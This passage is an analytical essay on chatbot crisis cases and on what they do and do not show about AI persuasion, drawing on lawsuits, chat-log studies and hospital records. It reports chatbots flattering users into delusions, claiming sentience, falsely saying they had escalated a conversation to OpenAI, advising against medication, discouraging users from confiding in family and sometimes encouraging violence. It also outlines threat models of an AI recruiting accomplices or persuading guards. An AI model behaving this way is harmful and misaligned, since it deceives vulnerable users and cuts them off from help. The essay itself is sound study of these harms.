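# Chatbot crisis cases as evidence about AI persuasion and manipulation of people

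## What the crisis cases are and what they are said to prove

Since 2023, and far more often since 2025, people have come to serious harm during long conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some became convinced that the chatbot was conscious, or that the people around them were plotting. Some lost jobs or marriages, some were hospitalized or jailed, and a few died. A crisis case is an episode in which a user comes to serious psychological or physical harm during heavy chatbot use. In many of the published stories, the conversations begin harmlessly and gradually go wrong, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The cases have drawn attention well outside psychiatry because they look like evidence on how far a language model can change what people believe and do, and whether a more capable one could do so on purpose.

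The worry that chatbots might trigger delusions is older than most of the cases. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist at Aarhus, suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that this might happen in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. He had no cases to report and was relying on his own experiments with ChatGPT and a gut feeling. As PsyPost summarised it in August 2025, his original argument relied on the "cognitive dissonance" of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine. Two years after the editorial, he had received messages from users and their relatives, the press had published stories about such cases, and he blamed flattery by chatbots. *Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) described how this could work. A user offers a slightly odd idea, the chatbot confirms it, the user returns with a bolder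 version, and the cycle repeats. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising in this way.

The term "AI psychosis", which spread online in 2025, is a media label and not a formal diagnosis. That August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association about the evidence: "There are just a lot of anecdotal stories." Harvard University (2026) reported that what clinicians see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from what the press describes. A search of the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at one American medical centre found such cases rare overall, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

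### How training for approval produces flattery

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a network that a company trains on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the company then trains it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the company asks people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their choices, and adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and nothing in it measures truth directly. If the raters slightly prefer being agreed with to being corrected, the reward model will give agreement higher scores, and training will make the chatbot more agreeable. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with,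 flatter and validate the user regardless of the truth.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested how often replies that agree with a user's mistake score higher than replies that correct it. For each factual question in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies of each kind and scored them with publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict human approval. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model draft several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Drafting more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest, which were the majority.

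Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons raters might reward agreement. A rater may share the user's misconception, or may prefer the reply that feels kinder and avoids embarrassing the user. The second reason seems more likely in the crisis cases, since few raters can share the belief that a particular chatbot has become conscious.

Approval training explains only part of chatbots' sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base model to finished product, on multiple-choice questions. Base models already leaned towards a claim included in the question, and leaned further if it was attributed to a professor. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, base models mostly kept the answer, while every further-trained version dropped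 it more often than its base did. A reply that named a wrong alternative had a stronger effect. The further-trained models switched to that alternative on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons, and in one family of models the comparison stage reduced it. Training after the base stage clearly makes models more likely to give way in conversation, which matters here because a user in a spiral can often get a chatbot to stop expressing doubt by objecting. The experiments used fairly small models and two-turn exchanges, so they don't show what happens over hundreds of messages.

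Østergaard tried a longer exchange himself. He opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. The chatbot praised his energy, asked for more ideas, and wrote a pitch for "a cosmic asset", a cryptocurrency tied to the positions of the planets. He acknowledges that this was one conversation and that he may have encouraged these responses. When he stopped pretending and asked whether it could see the problem, the chatbot explained the danger well.

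### Delusions, persuasion and manipulation

A delusion is a fixed false belief that does not give way to contrary evidence. Psychiatrists use the term "over-valued idea" for something between delusion and ordinary error, a belief that a person holds far beyond the evidence while remaining somewhat open to argument. The line between the two blurs in practice, but a man who thinks he has united quantum mechanics and gravity has an over-valued idea if he can admit a mistake in his algebra and carry on with a revised theory. He is deluded if he takes every mistake as further proof that he is right.

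Delusions and over-valued ideas can both wreck a life, but they provide different evidence about persuasion. A delusion resists argument, so once it has formed, an illness may be sustaining it with or without the chatbot. An over-valued idea still responds to what the person hears, so it is a more natural place to look for the effect of a flattering conversation. It is also less likely to bring someone to a hospital, and so to appear in medical records.

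Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons without hiding its aim, and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study treats deception, which is deliberately planting a false belief, as a form of manipulation. It treats coercion separately because coercion works by forcibly restricting a person's options.

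The crisis cases are hard to fit into this scheme because of the word "aimed". A sycophantic chatbot flatters because training rewarded flattery, and that alone gives no reason to think it is steering the user towards any particular belief. Halassa suggests in *AI Psychosis?* that the chatbot amplifies patterns already present in the user's thinking, and objects to reporting that casts it as a manipulative agent. Even if Halassa is right, flattery can wear down a person's judgement without any intent behind it, so the effect and the intent need separate evidence.

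A model's propensity for manipulation, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics, is also different from its efficacy, meaning how often people's beliefs or actions change as a result. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A chat log full of flattery is good evidence of what the model tends to write, but it does not establish how much the flattery influenced the reader.

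Amplification is the strengthening of a belief or tendency the user already had, while induction is the production of a belief the user did not have and would not otherwise have formed. That last condition is difficult to establish, because a belief can be new to a person and still be one that an illness already under way might have produced a month later. The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors, whose work Harvard University describes, sort cases by whether the AI was the catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object of a delusion. The catalyst category is the closest to induction, but it is not equivalent, since a catalyst may only hasten a delusion that would have developed anyway.

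### What people take the cases to prove

People who cite the crisis cases as a warning often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that chatbots can change what people believe, and the second is that they can change what people do. The third and strongest is that an AI with a goal could do both, choosing the people and the ends itself.

People often don't act on what they believe, so Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and action separately. Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and could then commit to an action, in principle and with money. In a crisis case, the action is usually better documented than the belief, because police and hospitals record what a person did, while relatives and reporters have to reconstruct what he believed and when he began to believe it.

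The claim about an AI with a goal adds two conditions that an ordinary crisis case does not meet. The AI has to choose the person, whereas the users in these cases selected themselves from a very large user base (ChatGPT had passed 900 million downloads by July 2025). It also has to choose the content. A man who ends up with a theory of everything may well have raised physics himself, and a chatbot trained for approval might have responded as enthusiastically to an unrelated idea. The usual reply is that nobody was trying to produce these effects, and that a system that tried would be much more effective. That may be right, but it is a prediction about other systems and needs evidence from outside these cases.

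The skill such an AI would need depends on whom it has to influence, and discussions of the danger tend to rely on one of three threat models.

Persuading the public means shifting opinion across a large population, for example before an election. A change of a point or two in the average may be enough. That change depends mainly on the typical effect and the number of people reached, and a rare extreme reaction barely affects it.

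Persuading a guard means winning over a particular person who controls something, such as an engineer with access to a secured server. Persuading someone else would not help. The guard may have had training and warnings, and nearby colleagues may notice odd behaviour.

Recruitment means getting people to act in the world on behalf of an AI or its goals. The AI can take whoever responds, so it could rely entirely on susceptible users, people whom a chatbot can influence far more easily than most, for whatever reason. Its success would depend on how many of these users there are, whether the AI can reach them, and whether they are useful once recruited.

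Crisis cases most resemble an AI recruiting accomplices, since they involve strong effects on a few people who selected themselves. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could persuade a guard who has been warned about manipulation, and almost no evidence about whether it could shift average opinion. Even as a model for recruitment they are limited, because someone who has stopped sleeping and fallen out with his family would be an unreliable accomplice.

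### When a case counts as evidence

A case supports a claim only so far as the case would be less likely if the claim were false. In symbols, with odds meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the case = odds before × P(case | claim true) / P(case | claim false)

If the case was about as likely either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change, however shocking the case is.

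Suppose that a million people use a chatbot heavily for a year, and that 300 of them would develop delusions in that year with or without it. One hypothesis is that the chatbot causes no delusions, and another is that it causes 30 more. If a user picked at random became delusional, that outcome was 1.1 times as likely under the second hypothesis (330 in a million) as under the first (300 in a million). Someone who gave the second hypothesis a 50% chance before learning of this case should now give it about 52%.

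A newspaper story is even weaker evidence, because reporters look for delusional users rather than sampling users at random. With at least 300 to find, they would have found some under either hypothesis. Even in a complete count, an extra 30 cases would be hard to distinguish from chance, which alone moves a yearly total of 300 by about 17 in either direction.

The details of a case can change the result a great deal. Suppose that only 3 of the 300 users had no psychiatric history and had a chat log in which the false belief first appears in the chatbot's messages, while 20 of the extra 30 fit that description. The chance that a randomly drawn user fits it is then 23 in a million under the hypothesis that includes the extra 30, and 3 in a million under the other. The ratio is nearly 8, so finding such a user would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to about 88%. The user's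 history and the origin of the belief can therefore matter more to the argument than how severe the outcome was. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but he called his own opinion uninteresting for much the same reason, and asked for experiments, clinical case reports and interviews with patients.

A case may still provide some evidence if the harm was coming anyway but the chatbot altered its course. Without the chatbot, a man who would have become paranoid regardless might not have fixated on one neighbour or picked up a knife. His case would then be weak evidence that chatbots produce new beliefs, and somewhat stronger evidence that they change actions. It would be very weak evidence that an AI could steer people it chose towards ends it chose, because undirected flattery could produce the same case even if no AI had that ability.

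## Establishing what the chatbot said and what the user did

Details such as who first raised a false belief are only as reliable as the record of the conversation. A full chat log is the best record of what a chatbot wrote. The excerpts that lawyers quote in a lawsuit are the next best, followed by press interviews and then what the user remembers months later. A full log is weaker evidence of what the user did, because it contains only what he chose to type about his life.

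### How each kind of record misleads

A full log preserves the exact words, but it can still give an incomplete account of the conversation. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, since a user who edits a message or asks for a new answer starts a new branch. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the logs of 19 users. They had to choose one branch of each conversation and leave out messages that the user never saw, although such messages can influence the replies. A log also doesn't show which statements are sincere. Someone who writes that he is a prophet may believe it or may be drafting a novel, and the same person can move from one to the other. One of the 19 users began by generating fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

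A legal complaint probably quotes the chatbot accurately, if only because the company has the full log and could expose a misquotation. But the plaintiff will choose the worst messages from what may be thousands, and the company's reply is selective too.

Reporters sometimes read the log too, but they can print only a little of it and often rely on the user for the rest. Micky Small told CBS News (*She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, 2026) that she went to the beach one April evening to meet a fellow Los Angeles writer called Aven, who never came. She can confirm that she made the trip, but only the log can establish how the idea of the meeting arose.

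Memory is good evidence of what an episode felt like, and fairly good evidence of what the person did. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Some had publicised work they had done with the chatbot, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and the interviews also describe lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Memory is much worse evidence of the order in which ideas appeared, because a person who now feels deceived by a chatbot has a strong motive to remember the idea as the chatbot's. Moore and colleagues say that interviews with many of their participants agreed with the logs, which is some reassurance on this point.

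### Five cases

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, is one of the best documented. He had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Then, in a conversation of more than a million words over 300 hours, he became convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole conversation, and *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports his findings.

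Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, and the chatbot assured him more than fifty times that it was, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, mostly psychiatrists, who reviewed his case along with others from the press. The chatbot then claimed to have used the theory, which they called "chronoarithmics", to break through a layer of encryption, and Brooks concluded that the world's computer infrastructure was in danger. Futurism recounts that when he asked what was happening, ChatGPT replied that he was "changing reality — from your phone". He began warning everybody he could find. When he misspelled the name of the theory, the chatbot adopted the new spelling, which suggests that it was following his lead more than pursuing a plan.

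The episode seriously harmed his personal life. After about three weeks, a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him give up the belief. His belief looks closer to an over-valued idea than to a delusion, because he kept checking it and outside contradiction eventually changed his mind, although most accounts call it a delusion.

A chat log is excellent evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but it does not show that the chatbot's statements about itself are true. Once Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review and had submitted "multiple critical flags". It had done neither, and had no means of doing so. Even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability.

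In June 2025, The New York Times reported that Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false world after a conversation with ChatGPT about whether reality is a simulation. According to the newspaper, ChatGPT advised him to stop taking prescribed medication, take more ketamine and have as little contact with people as possible. He followed the advice and cut ties with friends and family. When he later grew suspicious, the chatbot wrote that it had lied to him and manipulated him. This admission adds almost nothing to what the earlier messages show, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will also tend to agree when he accuses it of manipulation. The earlier messages are important because they contain specific advice that he then acted on.

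Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former marketing executive in Connecticut, posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT on Instagram and YouTube. He believed that people were trying to poison him and that his mother, with whom he lived, was spying on him. In the published exchanges, the chatbot told him that he was sane and that his risk of delusion was "near zero". It agreed that symbols on a restaurant receipt referred to his mother and a demon, and it suggested ways to test whether she was a spy. In August 2025, he killed her and then himself.

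The killing is certain, since the police found both bodies and medical examiners ruled on the deaths. The chats are harder to interpret. Soelberg chose what to post and presumably wanted to show that he was right, so he had little reason to include replies that questioned his beliefs. He also had earlier problems, with police reports of alcohol problems and suicide threats going back to 2018. The executor of his mother's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT accepted each "seed" of his delusional thinking and built it into a world of conspiracies. So even by the plaintiff's account, the delusional ideas started with Soelberg, and the chatbot allegedly added detail and confidence to his beliefs about his mother, whom he lived with.

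Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. His case has little to do with false belief. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They allege that it at first encouraged him to think positively, that from January it gave him information he could use to harm himself, and that it discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had bypassed its safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character.

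Both sides rely on the same log, and their accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. Neither claims that the chatbot gave him the idea of suicide. If his parents are right, the case is evidence that a chatbot can affect what someone does about suicidal thoughts they already have and whether anyone close to them can intervene.

The record of Jonathan Gavalas is the thinnest of the five. He was 36 when he died by suicide in October 2025, and his father has filed a wrongful-death suit over his conversations with Gemini. The suit alleges that the chatbot convinced him he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI "wife" while federal agents pursued him, and that the conversations led him to attempt an attack near Miami International Airport that could have killed many people. These are one side's claims about what Gemini wrote and why he acted. If the chat log supports them, this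 case would be the closest of the five to recruitment, because he would have acted in the world believing he was helping an AI. Even then, a chatbot with no goal of its own could have produced the same messages by playing along with a romantic thriller.

### What 391,562 messages from 19 users contain

Single cases don't show whether the striking quotations are typical even of the conversations they come from. To address this, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. They recruited participants through a survey for people whom chatbots had harmed psychologically and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Journalists referred some participants. Most of the messages whose model the researchers could identify came from conversations with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025.

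The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a message might do, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user saying that he feels cut off from others. There were too many messages to label by hand, so a language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) did it. For each code, it read a message along with the three before it and rated from 0 to 10 how well the code fitted the message. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, while those about self-harm and violence needed at least 9.

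To check the model, the researchers took ten messages that it had flagged and ten random ones for each code, 560 in all. Three of them labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the messages. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

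kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would have produced agreement on about 49% of the messages here. Correcting for this gives a kappa of .566. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at .613 on a related measure, so part of the problem is that the codes require judgement. But in the half of the check that used random messages, the model applied the code in question 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. Many of the published rates are therefore likely to be too high, by an amount that depends on the code.

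| What the message does | Average rate | Flagged by the model in the check | Confirmed by most human raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 14 | 13 | .886 |
| Chatbot gives the user or his ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 13 | 4 | .237 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 12 | 9 | .490 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 11 | 7 | .612 |
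| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 12 | 8 | .400 |
| User says he feels isolated | 1.6% | 10 | 9 | .900 |

The rates are averages across users, and each row indicates whether they refer to the chatbot's messages or the user's. Averaging across users matters because one person supplied 121,415 of the messages, nearly a third of the total.

The finding on sentience is well supported. In roughly one message in five, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness, and human readers nearly always agreed with the label. The figure for grand significance, 37.5%, is much less reliable, and it would be unwise to quote it as the frequency of grandiose flattery. Human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages that the model had flagged, and they often disagreed with each other about what counted. Such flattery does occur in the logs, though. One chatbot told a user that his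 idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

The preprint also contradicts itself, so different numbers have circulated. It reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 70% in another. It also reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The two counts may reflect different thresholds, since 15 users sent at least five messages of this kind. The summary that accompanies the published version, by Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), gives more than 70% and 15 of 19. The sycophancy figure also calls for caution because it includes replies that only restate what the user has said, which good listeners do too.

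The third contradiction is about how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence when a user expressed violent thoughts. The preprint gives 17% of cases in one place and a third in another, and the later summary gives 33.3%. The 17% figure looks like a mistake, since it matches the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence (16.7%). When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots acknowledged their pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

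These last percentages are based on few messages from even fewer people. Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. Only three users had five or more suicidal messages, and only two had five or more violent ones. The study relied on the model's labels for the chatbot's replies, but human raters who checked a sample of the labels confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages flagged as facilitating violence. Chatbots did sometimes encourage violence in these logs, but it is uncertain whether they did so in a third of cases or a tenth. In one log, a user wrote that he wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge.

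A larger limitation is that the study has no comparison group. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers dropped logs that did not appear to show delusions, so every log contains delusional thinking because of how they chose the sample. The rates can't be used to determine whether claims of sentience contribute to harm, because nobody has applied the same codes to equally heavy users who weren't harmed. If chatbots also claim feelings in a fifth of their messages to contented users of companion apps, the figure does little to explain what went wrong for these 19. The study also had no official diagnoses, and it can't show how common such conversations are.

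The researchers could at least use the logs to examine which kinds of messages tend to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Romantic messages from either side also predicted that the conversation would continue for more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may become romantic.

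*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same logs to test whether influence ran in both directions. The researchers compared a statistical model in which delusional messages from each side could raise the chance of more from the other with one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. The first fitted far better (a chi-squared of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom, where about 16 would be significant at the 0.1% level). This is good evidence that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's next ones. It is weaker evidence that they cause them, because a change of topic to prophecy, for example, could make delusional messages more likely from both sides. The comparison also doesn't show which side started, and an exported log may not show this either if the user first met the idea somewhere else.

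### Discouraging users from telling their families

Some of the most serious allegations concern what chatbots wrote about other people. Family members can intervene if they learn of a delusion or a suicide plan, so a chatbot that talks a user out of confiding in them can do harm without changing any of the user's beliefs about the world.

The Raine complaint gives the most detailed account. It alleges that in March 2025, after Adam had attempted suicide, ChatGPT advised him to seek medical attention, then a few hours later discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, the chatbot allegedly urged him not to. It also allegedly told Adam that his brother had seen only the version of Adam that Adam allowed him to see.

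OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". That does not contradict the allegation, because one log can contain a hundred referrals and several messages advising silence. The complaint itself describes both on a single day. The total also includes referrals to both helplines and people he knew, so it does not show how often the chatbot encouraged him to talk to his parents. OpenAI adds that Adam wrote that he had reached out to people close to him and been ignored, while his parents say he never told them he was suicidal. The full log could show what ChatGPT wrote about his mother, but not what happened at home.

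The other cases involve different kinds of pressure. Torres's chatbot reportedly advised him to spend less time with other people, which would cut him off from help even without any mention of secrecy. Soelberg's chatbot agreed that his mother was a threat, a belief that would make him unlikely to confide in her. Researchers who study cults and abusive relationships treat isolation as a technique of control, but in these conversations it could also arise when a user complains about his family and the chatbot takes his side.

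None of the 28 codes covers discouraging disclosure, so how often chatbots do it is unknown. The closest code, claiming a unique connection, applies when a chatbot contrasts itself with other people, as in "Even if no one else listens". At least 17 of the 19 users received five or more such messages. But a chatbot can write that and still urge someone to call his sister, so the count doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how often chatbots discourage disclosure. One of the individual logs that Moore and colleagues describe comes closer. A user who had doubts about AI sentience brought up articles and the views of people the user knew. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that the discovery had put him or her in danger.

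Simulations can test chatbots' behaviour more directly, but they can't show the harm to a real user's life. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London created a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis and had several chatbots talk to it. Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions and isolated it, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to de-escalate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

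Differences like these bear on the companies' most common defence, that the product has changed. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that newer ones respond better to people in distress. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of claim by taking real conversations from 18 users who had reported harm and replaying them to newer models. In the selected passages, the original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, at a rate of 86.2%. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 15.6%.

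That comparison exaggerates the progress because the researchers had picked passages in which the original replies were bad, and the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. GPT-4o scored 50.3% when they ran it again. Comparing 50.3% with 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement. But the improvement shrinks in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before a passage in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Since every test message came from a user who had been talking to the older chatbot, the results cannot show whether that user would have reached the same point with a newer one.

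## Checking whether the user was already ill

A chat log starts with the user's first message, so it contains little about their earlier health. Press accounts often report that the user had no history of mental illness. If that is true, the chatbot didn't merely reinforce a delusion they had been treated for years earlier. But the claim is hard to check, and a person with no history may still have been about to fall ill.

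### What "no psychiatric history" can hide

Saying that a user was not already ill can mean that he had never had a psychiatric diagnosis, that he had never been psychotic, or that nothing about him made psychosis more likely. Only the second was true of Ms. A, a patient described in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). She was a 26-year-old medical professional in California who had never had psychosis or mania, but she had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she took an antidepressant and a prescribed stimulant.

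The woman started using GPT-4o after being on call had left her with what she described as a "36-hour sleep deficit". Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later told her she wasn't crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother.

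The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She also went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother.

Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped her first delusions form. The delusions in her relapse arose largely without its encouragement, which they think supports the view that its role was partly coincidental. But the relapse is an imperfect test. The idea about her brother was already familiar to her, and she had also lost sleep, resumed the stimulant and stopped the antipsychotic, so nobody can say which of these mattered.

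Pierre and colleagues suspect that a careful clinical history would uncover something similar behind many of the press cases. They propose factors that a reporter could easily miss, such as undiagnosed mood disorders, recent trauma, cannabis, caffeine, relatives with psychosis, belief in the paranormal, and a willingness to suspend disbelief. But most adults have at least one of these factors, so if they all count as predispositions, the claim that chatbots harm only predisposed people could hardly be false. A risk factor helps to explain the cases only if it is more common among users who became delusional than among equally heavy users who stayed well, and a case report can't establish that.

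Missed histories also weaken the cases that look most convincing. In the earlier example of a million heavy users, finding one with no history and a log in which the chatbot introduced the belief was strong evidence, because only 3 of the 300 users who would have become delusional anyway fitted that description. Suppose another 20 of the 300 seem to fit it because nobody discovered their history. The million users would then include 43 who seem to fit if the chatbot adds cases and 23 if it doesn't, instead of 23 and 3. Finding one would raise the probability that the chatbot adds cases from 50% to only 65%, instead of 88%.

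The case of a Danish student in his twenties is harder to explain by earlier illness. Doctors found no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no physical disease, and his smartwatch data showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. Three months before he was admitted to hospital, he had uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

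He was under strain at the time, with a thesis to finish, a dying relative and two seriously ill parents. He and the psychiatrist who treated him both think the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT. They may be right, and this is about as strong as evidence from a single case can be. But everyone with a manic illness has a first episode, often in early adulthood, and no history of mania before it.

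### What psychiatric records contain

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee looked for cases of AI psychosis in the centre's records and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 mental-health patients for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they excluded records that were unrelated to AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters sorted the remaining 73 patients by reading their notes.

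The raters classified 28 patients as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had brought on or worsened their symptoms. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 used chatbots for harmless purposes such as finding recipes.

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
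| Harmless chatbot use | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The Russian science journalist Лищук (2026) reports in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* that the AI psychosis group differed from the group with delusions about AI at p = 0.03 and from the harmless users at p = 0.006. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The AI psychosis group and the group with delusions about AI had only 28 patients each, so the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 76% in the first and from 15 to 47% in the second.

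Age may explain some of it. The AI psychosis patients were significantly younger than the others, and young people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode. Record-keeping may also contribute, because doctors have more reason to ask about recent activities when they meet a psychotic patient for the first time. A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean the patient was healthy beforehand. Лищук reports no significant difference between the groups in earlier psychiatric admissions, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts, but the groups were so small that a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

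The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case, using the four roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed. They called it an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in 6 (21%), a catalyst of new symptoms in 3 (11%) and a co-author in 1. Since they called it a catalyst in only three cases, they must have given it a different role in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes.

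The amplifier label also covers patients in their first episode. Harvard University describes an amplifier as worsening symptoms in patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. But only 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were past their first episode, so at least 7 of the 18 "amplifier" patients were still in theirs. Their existing symptoms may have been only days or weeks old when the chatbot began to reinforce them.

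Psychiatric News lists two limits of the study: it covered a single site, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system. The raters also relied on notes by clinicians who had not set out to investigate the chatbot's role. The researchers point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. Growing chatbot use and growing awareness among staff could explain the difference, so the timing is weak evidence about that model.

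Østergaard's group had done a similar search in Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

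Eleven patients in 54,000 is about 0.02%, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. The similarity may be partly luck, because the Danish assessors counted any case in which a chatbot may have contributed and did not require a diagnosis of psychosis. Both figures are shares of psychiatric patients, not chatbot users, and both depend on a clinician having mentioned the chatbot in writing.

The Danish student's admission shows how little a note may contain. He mentioned in the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody pursued it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article on chatbot delusions and contacted the journalist. The extent of his grandiosity became clear only when his psychiatrist read the full log, and his final diagnosis was a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

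### What a first episode can mean

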